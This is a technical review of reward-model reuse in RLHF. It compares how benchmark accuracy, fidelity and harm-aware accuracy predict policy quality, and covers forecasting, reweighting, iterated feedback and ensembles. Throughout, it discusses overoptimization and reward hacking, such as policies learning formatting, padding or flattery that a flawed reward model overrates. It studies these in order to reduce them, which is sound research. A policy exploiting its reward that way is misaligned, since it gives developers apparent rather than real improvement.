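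In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) developed a method for learning a reward, mainly on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. They then repeated it on a model from another family, Gemma 3 4B, with the same expert answers. The reward depends on eight features of an answer, such as its length and a helpfulness rating. A simple classifier learns which combinations of features distinguish expert answers from the policy's own, and the researchers refit it as the policy changes.

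Each policy was first trained to imitate the expert answers and then trained on the reward. The reward stage raised the Qwen policy's win rate against its original version from 79.0% to 85.8%, and the Gemma policy's from 50.1% to 61.8%. In both cases, the reward classifier had been trained on outputs from the policy it scored, so the results support reusing the training method but provide little evidence about whether a reward model trained for Qwen would work for Gemma.

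A developer can follow this advice only if the training data is available, and many public reward models are released without it. Preference data that suited one policy may also contain few answers like those of another. Retraining costs more than downloading a reward model, though much less than collecting new human comparisons. It makes the most sense when the policy belongs to a family with few public reward models, or when a trial run with a downloaded reward model produces as little improvement as the Llama-based reward models did for Tulu.

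## How well benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

Developers usually choose a public reward model by its benchmark score, because training a policy on every candidate would cost too much. In PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, the top-scoring reward model barely improved the policy, but this result comes from a single policy. Across other experiments, the correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy ranges from −0.89 to 0.77. Much of this variation comes from which reward models the researchers compared and which prompts and answers they used to measure accuracy.

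### Large gaps on the benchmark, small gaps after training

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained Tulu 2 13B with PPO on each of four reward models. Each reward model had 13 or 70 billion parameters and was trained on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of six datasets. The table compares each reward model's RewardBench score with the results of using it to select the best of 16 outputs and to train the policy. The last two columns give the trained policy's scores on school mathematics and on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test judged by a language model.

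| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | Policy average after PPO | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 31.6 |

The policy started at an average of 56.8, so all four reward models helped. Their RewardBench scores span almost 19 points, but the final averages differ by at most 1.2, and the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the lowest average. The correlation is −0.35, but with only four reward models a correlation has to exceed 0.95 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

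Gaps of around a point could be noise, but the four reward models ranked in the same order when Ivison and colleagues repeated the training with extra mathematics and coding prompts. The two trained on UltraFeedback alone were therefore probably slightly better for this policy, regardless of their RewardBench scores.

The average also hides larger differences. One 70B reward model was best for mathematics and the other was clearly best on AlpacaEval 2, so no single score could have predicted both results. In one case, the choice of training prompts mattered far more than the choice of reward model. A policy built on Llama 3 averaged 65.8 after training with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, but only 58.9 when the prompts included the extra mathematics and coding questions. Its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6, a drop that no test of the reward model alone would have predicted.

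*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. Chen and colleagues saved reward models at many points during training, with accuracy ranging from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used them to train three small T5 language models to answer ambiguous factual questions. For all three qualities, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy. They suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting.

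The evidence for this paradox is weak. Three other reward models judged the policies, with accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, so the judges were hardly more accurate than the best reward models under test. Moderately accurate reward models are also more likely to produce the best policy by luck, because there are more of them. If only luck separated the policies trained with ten reward models, the most accurate reward model would produce the best policy one time in ten. The experiment used one dataset and one reward model architecture, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

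### Ten reward models with different amounts of noise

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) controlled how their reward models differed by training ten copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 105,000 comparisons and randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then used each reward model to improve the same Llama policy, once by best-of-n with 1,280 samples per prompt and once by PPO without a KL penalty.

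Each reward model in turn served as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations of proxy and gold reward. For each one, Wen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

share of possible gain = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

J is the average gold reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised for the proxy, and π* is a policy optimised in the same way for the gold reward. A value of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold reward, and a negative value means optimising for the proxy made the policy worse.

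The Spearman correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this share was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. The paper's abstract calls the relationship weak, but "moderate" would be more accurate. Kendall's correlation was 0.66 under best-of-n and 0.47 under PPO, which means that when two of these reward models were compared, the more accurate one gave the better result about 83% and 73% of the time, respectively.

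Accuracy was less useful for finding the best reward model. Wen and colleagues scored the most accurate model 1 if its policy ranked first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on. The average score was 0.52 under PPO, compared with an expected 0.31 from choosing at random among nine models.

Even 0.61 is probably too high an estimate for real reward models. Reversing labels creates a spread of quality that makes the reward models easier to rank. It also makes them differ in just one way, because random label noise should lower accuracy on nearly every kind of answer. Public reward models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, such as favouring long answers or flattery.

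Wen and colleagues ran two further tests that suggest how much the spread in accuracy matters. In one, they trained reward models on the same data, starting from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the other, they trained reward models on increasing amounts of data. The correlation under best-of-n was much lower in the second test, possibly because those reward models had similar accuracies.

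The 0.61 is also imprecise, since all 90 combinations come from the same ten reward models. When Wen and colleagues studied KL penalties with these reward models, they reported a correlation of 0.48 without a penalty and 0.67 with β = 0.05. A penalty may make the outcome easier to predict, but it didn't help accuracy identify the best reward model. The average score for the top choice fell from 0.52 to 0.40.

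Wen and colleagues also examined whether accuracy predicts overoptimization. If a reward model's errors are independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy a determines how much of an increase in proxy reward is real:

real share = sin²(180° × (a − ½))

An accuracy of 65% means that 21% of the increase is real, and 75% means that half of it is. The actual reward models often departed from this relationship. When the model trained on unaltered labels provided the gold reward, that reward hardly fell as best-of-n used more samples. It fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold reward came from the model trained with 15% of its labels reversed. Combinations of proxy and gold model with similar accuracy could behave either way, so a developer can't judge from accuracy alone how far it is safe to optimise.

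### Which prompts and answers to test on

RewardBench's answers come from many models. To test whether the policy's own answers are more informative, Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on answers from the Llama policy and from three other models. The table gives the Spearman correlation between accuracy on each set of answers and the result.

| Source of the test answers | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
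| Llama 3 8B, the policy itself | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RewardBench's original answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Accuracy measured on the policy's own answers was the best predictor of results for PPO and the worst for best-of-n. Even for PPO, its advantage over accuracy measured on RewardBench's answers was no larger than the typical variation between random samples of answers.

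This seems to conflict with the finding of Razin and colleagues that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy trained a policy poorly. The likely explanation is that the two sets of reward models varied in different ways. Randomly reversed labels should damage a reward model about equally on answers from any source, so the source of the test answers matters little. Razin and colleagues' reward models differed in the source of their training answers, as public reward models do. A developer choosing among public reward models therefore has good reason to test them on the policy's own answers, though this doesn't guarantee a better prediction.

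In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the quality of the test answers mattered more than which model wrote them. The most informative pairs for best-of-n contained a middling answer and a worse one, while those for PPO contained a very good answer and a middling one. PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring outputs, so the reward model has to judge good answers correctly too.

More answers per prompt also helped, but only slightly. Five answers form ten pairs, and using all ten instead of one raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of answers, collecting more answers per prompt was generally better than collecting more prompts. For a fixed number of annotator comparisons, extra answers helped with best-of-n but not significantly with PPO.

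Testing the reward model on the same subject as the policy helped predict the policy's results under best-of-n selection, but not under PPO training. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with the policy's mathematics results, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on chat. Under PPO, the correlation between mathematics accuracy and mathematics results was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's answers to others. The wording of the prompts still mattered under PPO, as accuracy became a worse predictor of the results when GPT-4o rewrote more of the test prompts.

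### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues replaced the artificial gold reward with human votes. In 2024, they selected nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. The policy wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer the reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and a randomly chosen answer became the rejected one.

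Frick and colleagues then put the nine trained policies on Chatbot Arena for six days, along with three unmodified Llama models. Users cast 12,190 blind votes. The original policy scored 1178, and the table shows the difference between each trained policy's score and that one. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 points.

| Reward model used for training | Arena score | Change from the original policy |
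|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | +31 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | +26 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | +22 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | +11 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | −5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | −6 |

Four reward models clearly improved the policy, and four others left it no better. The largest gain, 38 points, corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the original policy. Larger reward models did not consistently do better. The one with 340 billion parameters came last, and the smaller InternLM2 model did much better than the larger one.

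RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. The best of Frick and colleagues' own measures, based on agreement with human votes, had a correlation of 0.77. Agreement in the weakest prompt categories predicted the result better, with a peak correlation of 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

The human votes probably predict better because most of the training prompts came from the same collection of Chatbot Arena conversations as the test comparisons, and users of the same site judged the trained policies. Benchmarks don't usually match the training prompts and final judges this closely, so a developer training a policy for medical or legal questions shouldn't expect the same correlation.

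The small number of reward models is a more serious limit. The Arena scores themselves are fairly precise, but with nine reward models the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared more than 70 combinations of measures and prompt categories. If none had any predictive value and all were independent, the best would typically reach a correlation of about 0.75 by chance. The combinations overlap a lot, so the best chance result would probably be lower, but 0.77 is still likely an overestimate.

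The experiment also used only one policy and an offline training method. Dou and colleagues improved the same Llama policy using PPO with a 27B Skywork reward model, whereas the Skywork model of that size in the table did not raise the policy's Arena score. Whether a reward model appears useful can therefore depend on how developers train the policy and measure the result.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

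Newer reward models often write an explanation before choosing between two answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks: 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2 (split into pairs), and 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE's human votes.

The researchers then used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average on eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B, but performance collapsed during training with RRM-32B.

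Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the written explanations. In one of their examples, a user is upset after a bad presentation, and one answer is kind while the other is clinical and insensitive. A reward model might correctly choose the kind answer, but because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points instead of becoming more considerate.

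To measure this, Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled a reference explanation for each pair and checked whether the reward model's explanation identified the same decisive difference. Lai and colleagues then calculated a fidelity score:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with a wrong explanation)

On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had a wrong explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The two models were almost equally accurate, but their fidelity scores, which count only correct verdicts with correct explanations, were 30.6% and 44.5%. Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, the correlation with the policy's average score was 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy, depending on the benchmark, and 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity.

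That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the correlation works out at 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still predicts better, but accuracy is no longer such a poor predictor. All six are versions of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, and Lai and colleagues trained two of them to give better explanations.

One of the six is a counterexample. After extra training on verdicts alone, Qwen3-14B's fidelity on HelpSteer3 fell from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy trained with it scored slightly higher (59.4 instead of 59.1). The collapse with RRM-32B is good evidence that two reward models with equal accuracy can have opposite effects, but weaker evidence that faulty explanations caused the difference, since the two also differ in size and training. The fidelity score also doesn't apply to ordinary reward models, which return a number without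 an explanation.

### Ignoring harmless errors

Shang and colleagues developed a correction that works for ordinary reward models. Besides the items that standard accuracy counts as correct, their harm-aware accuracy accepts those where

highest score of a rejected answer < average score of the policy's own answers

A wrong order among such low scores is usually harmless. Calculating this requires a few samples from the policy for each prompt (ten in their experiment), which takes little compute compared with a training run.

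The researchers used 13 public reward models to train each of four small policies on about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts, with ArmoRM as the gold reward. They normalised the scores in every training batch, so differences in scale between reward models can't explain the results. The table gives Spearman correlations between accuracy and the increase in gold reward, calculated from the numbers they report.

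| Accuracy measure | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | OLMo-2-1B-SFT | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, training prompts | 0.14 | −0.11 | −0.21 | 0.34 |
| Harm-aware, training prompts | 0.29 | 0.40 | −0.18 | 0.34 |
| Standard, RewardBench 2 prompts | −0.24 | −0.40 | −0.89 | 0.18 |

Harm-aware accuracy predicted better than standard accuracy for the two Llama policies and about equally well for the others. For the Qwen policy, the two measures were almost identical for every reward model. The untrained base model probably wrote such poor answers that the benchmark's rejected answers almost always scored above the base model's average.

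With 13 reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so none of the correlations on the training prompts differs reliably from zero. The harm-aware correction still led to a better choice of reward model for both Llama policies. It ranked GRM-Llama3.2-3B first, which produced the largest gain for both. Standard accuracy ranked OffsetBias first, which gave 26% less improvement on the larger Llama policy and 18% less on the smaller one. For OLMo, the correction led to a worse choice, with 22% less improvement than the best reward model, compared with 16% less for the standard choice.

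Weighting each benchmark item by how likely the policy was to write its answers didn't consistently strengthen the correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's performance. Shang and colleagues conclude that errors on improbable answers were not a main reason the correlations in their experiment were weak.

Shang and colleagues relabelled the RewardBench 2 pairs with ArmoRM, so the benchmark and the final measurement used the same standard of quality. On the relabelled pairs, the most accurate reward model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, which comes from the developers of RewardBench 2. Of the 13 reward models, it produced the smallest gain for OLMo and was among the bottom four for each of the other policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy, 39%, but produced the second-largest gain for both OLMo and the larger Llama policy.

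A low benchmark score was still a useful warning in one case. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward had the second-lowest accuracy on RewardBench 2, at 47%. It lowered the gold reward of the smaller Llama policy by 1.95 and of the Qwen policy by 0.97, although it raised OLMo's gold reward more than any other reward model did. No other reward model lowered any policy's gold reward in this experiment. Its accuracy on the training prompts was a reasonable 83%, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

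Shang and colleagues found similar advantages for harm-aware accuracy when they used a newer Skywork model instead of ArmoRM as the gold reward for the smaller Llama policy, and when they had GPT models judge the trained policies' answers.

### Why prediction is often weak

**Narrow range.** A test that separates good from bad reward models easily can be nearly useless among the best ones. Suppose benchmark scores and policy quality have a correlation r across all reward models. If a developer considers only a group whose benchmark scores have k times the usual standard deviation, the correlation within that group is

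r·k / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

This formula assumes a linear relationship with equal scatter throughout. If r is 0.8, halving the spread reduces the correlation to 0.55, and quartering it reduces the correlation to 0.32. Developers usually choose from the top of a leaderboard, where the spread is narrow. The same effect may partly explain why RewardBench 2's correlation with selection results falls when very weak reward models are left out.

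In Shang and colleagues' experiment, the standard accuracy of the 13 reward models on the training prompts ranged only from 78% to 86%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. They measured each model's accuracy on 500 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 points. Some of this error cancels when the models are compared, because they all judged the same answers, but many of the accuracy ranks must still be uncertain.

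Disagreement among annotators also limits how accurate a judge can be. On PPE's human votes, Lai and colleagues measured 62.7% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, the model they trusted to check explanations, and 65.1% for RRM-32B, the reward model whose policy collapsed. When scores are this close, a lead of two or three points may reflect particular voters' tastes more than the judge's quality.

A benchmark can measure a reward model's accuracy correctly, but on prompts and answers that differ from those in the policy's training. For all four of Shang and colleagues' policies, standard accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the result less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. Using the training prompts does not fully solve the problem, as InternLM2-1.8B-Reward shows. A policy also writes new kinds of answer as it trains, and no fixed test set contains them.

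Benchmark accuracy gives every error equal weight. Two reward models can both be right on 90% of pairs, even if one makes scattered mistakes and the other always errs in favour of padding. A policy can exploit the second much more easily. Accuracy also doesn't measure differences in reward variance.

**Tuning to the benchmark.** When developers choose training data and settings by benchmark score, some of the top-scoring reward model's lead comes from luck or a good fit to the test's particular prompts. The highest-scoring of many outputs tends to have an inflated score for the same reason. Frick and colleagues also acknowledge that benchmark items may leak into training data, and they propose collecting new votes regularly.

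In one case from Lai and colleagues' experiment, a more accurate reward model did not produce a better policy. Training Qwen3-8B to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%. The policy trained with the improved reward model averaged 57.6, compared with 58.1 for the policy trained with the original.

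## Checking and refitting a reward model before reuse

Benchmark scores are a weak guide to how a policy will turn out, so developers can also check the reward model on samples from their own policy. These checks take little compute and require no training. If one reveals a problem, the developer can sometimes refit the reward model instead of discarding it.

### Forecasting what a new reward model will change

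Suppose a developer is training a policy on one reward model and wants to switch to another. Wang and colleagues forecast the effect on any behaviour they can measure, such as the number of headers in an answer:

1. Sample about 16 answers from the current policy for each of a few hundred prompts.
2. Score every answer with both reward models, on the scales that training will use.
3. For each prompt, calculate the covariance between the behaviour and the change in score, then average over the prompts.

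change in behaviour ≈ κ × average over prompts of Cov(f, r_new − r_old)

Here f measures the behaviour, and κ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. If the answers that gain most from the switch also have more headers, training should produce more headers.

The formula follows from a single small training step, which multiplies the probability of each answer by about e^(ηA), where A is the answer's score minus the average and η is the step size. This changes the average of f by about η·Cov(f, r). Subtracting the old reward model's result from the new one's gives η·Cov(f, r_new − r_old). The arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels here too.

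Here is an invented case with four answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Headers | Words | Old score | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| B | 2 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| C | 4 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| D | 6 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.04 |

The average change is 0.01. For headers, the covariance is (3 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.03) / 4 = 0.05. For words, it is (100 × 0.03 + 0 + 0 + 100 × 0.03) / 4 = 1.5. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, κ was between 41 and 49 after 200 steps. With κ = 45, the forecast is about 2 more headers and 68 more words per answer. A developer who only wanted more headers would learn in advance that the answers will also get longer.

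To test the method, the researchers made eight altered copies of a small reward model. Each copy had a different combination of bonuses for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth copy kept the original bonuses as a control. The researchers finalized every forecast, then trained six partly trained Qwen3-1.7B policies on each of the nine copies, for a total of 54 runs of 200 steps each.

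The researchers left out two of the edits because they made many answers hit the length limit, following a rule set in advance. The other six edits and four kinds of formatting gave 24 forecasts. Twenty of these had the same sign for all six policies, and all 20 were correct. The covariance also explained 82% of the standardised change in headers, list markers and length.

A more obvious method is to delete a feature from each answer and measure how much further the score drops under the new reward model. Forecasts based on these drops got the same 20 directions right but explained only 50% of the change. For length, they explained 7%, while the covariance explained 84%. The reward models with a larger bonus for headers had also started to give higher scores to long answers that contain headers, and deleting the headers doesn't measure this effect.

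The 82% somewhat overstates the forecast's accuracy because the researchers fitted κ to the same runs. In a stricter test, they kept κ fixed and replaced the small reward model with three better ones, two built on Qwen and one on Llama. The forecast direction was correct in all seven cases where the forecast was consistent, and the forecast explained 66% of the change. However, with the Llama-based reward model, the policy added about 3.5 times as many headers as predicted, so the forecast is more reliable for the direction of a change than for its size.

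The method also can't flag behaviour that is missing from the samples. If none of the sampled answers flatters the user, the covariance with flattery is zero, even if the new reward model scores flattery very highly.

### How long the forecast lasts

The same calculation can forecast quality if f is the gap between the proxy reward and the gold reward, but a stronger judge must then score the samples too. The forecast ranking of the six edits by their effect on the gap had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. A short trial run would have been just as misleading, because the observed ranking of the edits also reversed between step 25 and step 200.

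The three real replacements kept their order to the end. The gap shrank most with the Qwen-based reward model trained on 80,000 comparisons and least with the Llama-based one. Three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, but the forecast was also right that the gap would shrink and the gold reward would rise in every case.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the reversal depends on how far the policy moves. The edits that lowered the bonus for headers moved the policy furthest from its starting point, and none of the real replacements lowered that bonus. In a later experiment, they recalculated the covariance after 400 steps of training with a lower formatting bonus. The incentive to remove formatting had doubled under a strong KL penalty and changed sign under a weaker one. But the gold reward in that experiment did not fall as the policy moved further, so the explanation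 is incomplete.

A smaller gap also doesn't guarantee better answers, since the gap can shrink because the proxy reward fell. The researchers applied the method retrospectively to 13 earlier repairs, such as length penalties. At step 100, the forecasts correlated at 0.97 with the change in the gap but only 0.40 with the change in gold reward.

The researchers recommend repeating the calculation at a checkpoint. This takes little compute, since the calculation used only 3,200 sampled answers per policy, while each 200-step run took about 14 GPU-hours.

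### Previewing the trained policy

A covariance doesn't give the developer any answers to read. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) builds a stand-in for the trained policy from existing policies, which must all have been trained from the same starting model π₀ but on different rewards.

By the formula behind DPO, the log ratio log(π/π₀) of a fully trained policy can stand in for its reward. If the new reward is α₁r₁ + α₂r₂, and π₁ and π₂ are the best policies for r₁ and r₂, then the best policy for the new reward is proportional to

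π₀(y | x) · [π₁(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]^α₁ · [π₂(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]^α₂

Suppose both weights are 0.5. A policy trained for accuracy is four times as likely as π₀ to give some answer, and a policy trained for brevity is half as likely as π₀ to give it. The preview then makes the answer √(4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 times as likely as π₀ does, before all probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. In practice, the program approximates this by combining the policies one token at a time.

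To find the weights for a new reward model, the researchers score a set of sampled answers with it and subtract each prompt's average score. They then fit a linear regression of these scores on the log ratios of the existing policies. Coverage, the share of variation that the regression explains on held-out answers, indicates whether the existing policies are varied enough to imitate the new one.

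When the new reward mixed correctness and length on mathematics problems, the preview came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. A harder test previewed training on an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. A preview using five policies trained on smaller Skywork reward models matched the trained policy's reward gain and was closer to that policy in KL divergence than a second training run on the 8-billion-parameter model was. A preview using nine policies trained on other teams' reward models recovered less of the gain.

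Low coverage was a useful warning that a prediction might fail. The researchers removed each policy in turn from three collections and tried to predict it from the rest. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than π₀ was. Of the 23 predictions with higher coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with lower coverage. In a fourth collection, coverage was near zero but the predictions still recovered more than half of the gain, so no single coverage threshold works for every collection.

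These tests show whether the preview resembles the trained policy, but that policy may itself be bad. A developer can judge the policy by reading the preview's answers, but Hamidieh and colleagues did not test whether previews reveal unintended effects such as rare failures. Most of the language models had only 0.6 billion parameters. The method suits a laboratory that has already trained many policies from one starting model, because training a set of them just for the preview would take more compute than the training run the preview replaces.

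### Reweighting the old comparisons

If a reward model looks unsuitable for the answers a policy is moving towards, more data of the same kind may not help. Suppose answers get better up to 200 words and worse beyond that, but the reward model can only learn a straight line relating length to quality. The starting policy mostly writes 100 to 200 words, so the fitted line slopes upwards. A million more comparisons from that policy would only make the estimate of that slope more precise. Once training has pushed answers to 250 words or more, the line that fits them best slopes downwards.

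*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses this problem in general. When a reward model can't represent the gold reward exactly, ordinary training finds the approximation that works best on the starting policy's outputs. Even with unlimited data, this is usually not the best approximation for a later policy.

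Their remedy reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write:

loss = the average over old pairs of w × [−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

w = [π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x)] / [π₁(y⁺ | x) · π₁(y⁻ | x)]

π₁ is the policy that wrote the pairs and π is the current policy. If π writes the preferred answer three times as often as π₁ did and the rejected answer half as often, the pair counts 1.5 times. In the example about length, the few old pairs with more than 200 words would gain weight until the line sloped downwards.

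Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too long, so the researchers do it after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they also reset PPO's value network and measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one.

Three rounds of this raised a Pythia policy's win rate against reference summaries of Reddit posts from 62.9% to 73.6%, and a Qwen2.5 policy's from 80.5% to 89.6%, with the gold reward model as judge. The gains on short chat prompts were about three points.

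The weights may have contributed little to these gains because they were almost equal. Probability ratios multiply over tokens, so if the current policy is 10% more likely to write each token of a 106-token answer, the ratio for the whole answer is about 24,000. A few pairs would then dominate the loss. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues limit each pair's weight to 10 and then raise it to the power 0.001. The maximum weight is therefore 1.0023, and a pair that has become 24,000 times less likely still has a weight of 0.99.

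In the researchers' ablations, which were single runs with a Pythia policy, ordinary PPO reached a win rate of 59.6%. Changing only the reference point of the KL penalty raised it to 67.5%, close to the 68.6% that the full method reached with two rounds. A third round brought the full method to 71.7%. The researchers did not report a run with a reward model retrained on equally weighted pairs, which would have isolated the effect of the weights. The argument about bias is sound, but these experiments are weak evidence that reweighting corrects the bias in language models.

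The method also requires π₁(y | x) for every old answer. A developer who collected comparisons from a saved checkpoint can calculate these probabilities. The answers used to train a downloaded reward model often came from many models, some of them closed, and the developer may not have the comparisons at all. If the old data contain no 300-word answers, no choice of weights can show how people would judge them.

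### Collecting fresh comparisons

New labels on the current policy's answers can fill that gap. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes updating both the reward model and the policy about once a week with fresh human feedback. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls repeated collection like this effective but expensive and slow.

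Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how best to run such a loop. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the annotator, labelling pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They then trained a much smaller reward model and optimised a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy against it. They repeated most versions of the loop with eight random seeds.

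Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth round in every version tested. For most versions, the gains levelled off after three rounds. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results.

Pooling may help because, by the fourth round, the pooled dataset is four times the size of a single round's and still contains comparisons of the early, weaker answers. In the HalfCheetah experiments, new policies learned badly from reward models trained mostly on good behaviour, so discarding old comparisons may be risky for a developer who plans to reuse the reward model. Wolf and colleagues also tried drawing a fixed number of comparisons from all the rounds. When they combined this with continuing from the latest policy, they got the worst results, which suggests the amount of data was important.

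Restarting from the original policy in each round was reliable but lost earlier progress. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. So if a policy has already learned to exploit a borrowed reward model, the developer should probably restart the policy as well as correct the reward model.

Wolf and colleagues used tiny models and a simulated annotator, whose labels were unaffected by fatigue or changes of mind. Their results are therefore better evidence of how to organise the rounds than of how many rounds a large model would need.

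### Combining several reward models

A developer who can't pay for new labels can combine several reward models and hope that the others offset a false high score from one. Averaging five networks worked well in a grid world, but the evidence for language models is more mixed.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained T5 language models from scratch at three sizes, with five models per size that differed only in random seed. They then turned each one into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and chat. Reward models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same answers.

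Ensembles of five beat single reward models in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Those whose members had different pretraining did better than those that differed only in the later stage. A short calculation shows why shared errors matter so much. If each reward model's error has variance e² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of k reward models has error variance

e² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

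If five reward models each have a typical error of e, and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores reduces the typical error only to 77% of e, compared with 45% if the errors were independent. At the same correlation, averaging more models could not reduce it below 71% of e.

Eisenstein and colleagues found some errors that every reward model in an ensemble shared. Even with ensembles, policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chat policies overused formulaic answer formats.

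*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was more optimistic about ensembles, but it used a gold reward model to label the data. Human labels may contain biases, such as a preference for certain formats, that every member of an ensemble learns.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), researchers have done this by having several small output layers share one network, by training small add-ons called LoRA adapters, and by averaging the weights of several reward models into one. LoRA ensembles worked better against reward hacking than ensembles of output layers. But all these methods save compute by sharing one pretrained model, and in the T5 experiments, shared pretraining made the members' errors alike.

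Downloaded reward models built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen should differ more than T5 models with different seeds, but their scores may be on different scales. If one model scores every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others do, the lowest score for each answer always comes from that model, and the rest have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this with a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero. A developer using downloaded models would have to subtract each model's average for the prompt and put the scores on a common scale before combining them.

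### A judge that stays calibrated

A score would be easier to reuse if it were a trustworthy probability. A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested whether a judge stays calibrated while a policy trains on its scores. Their own company, FuturixAI, made the judge, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an extra output layer trained for multiple-choice decisions.

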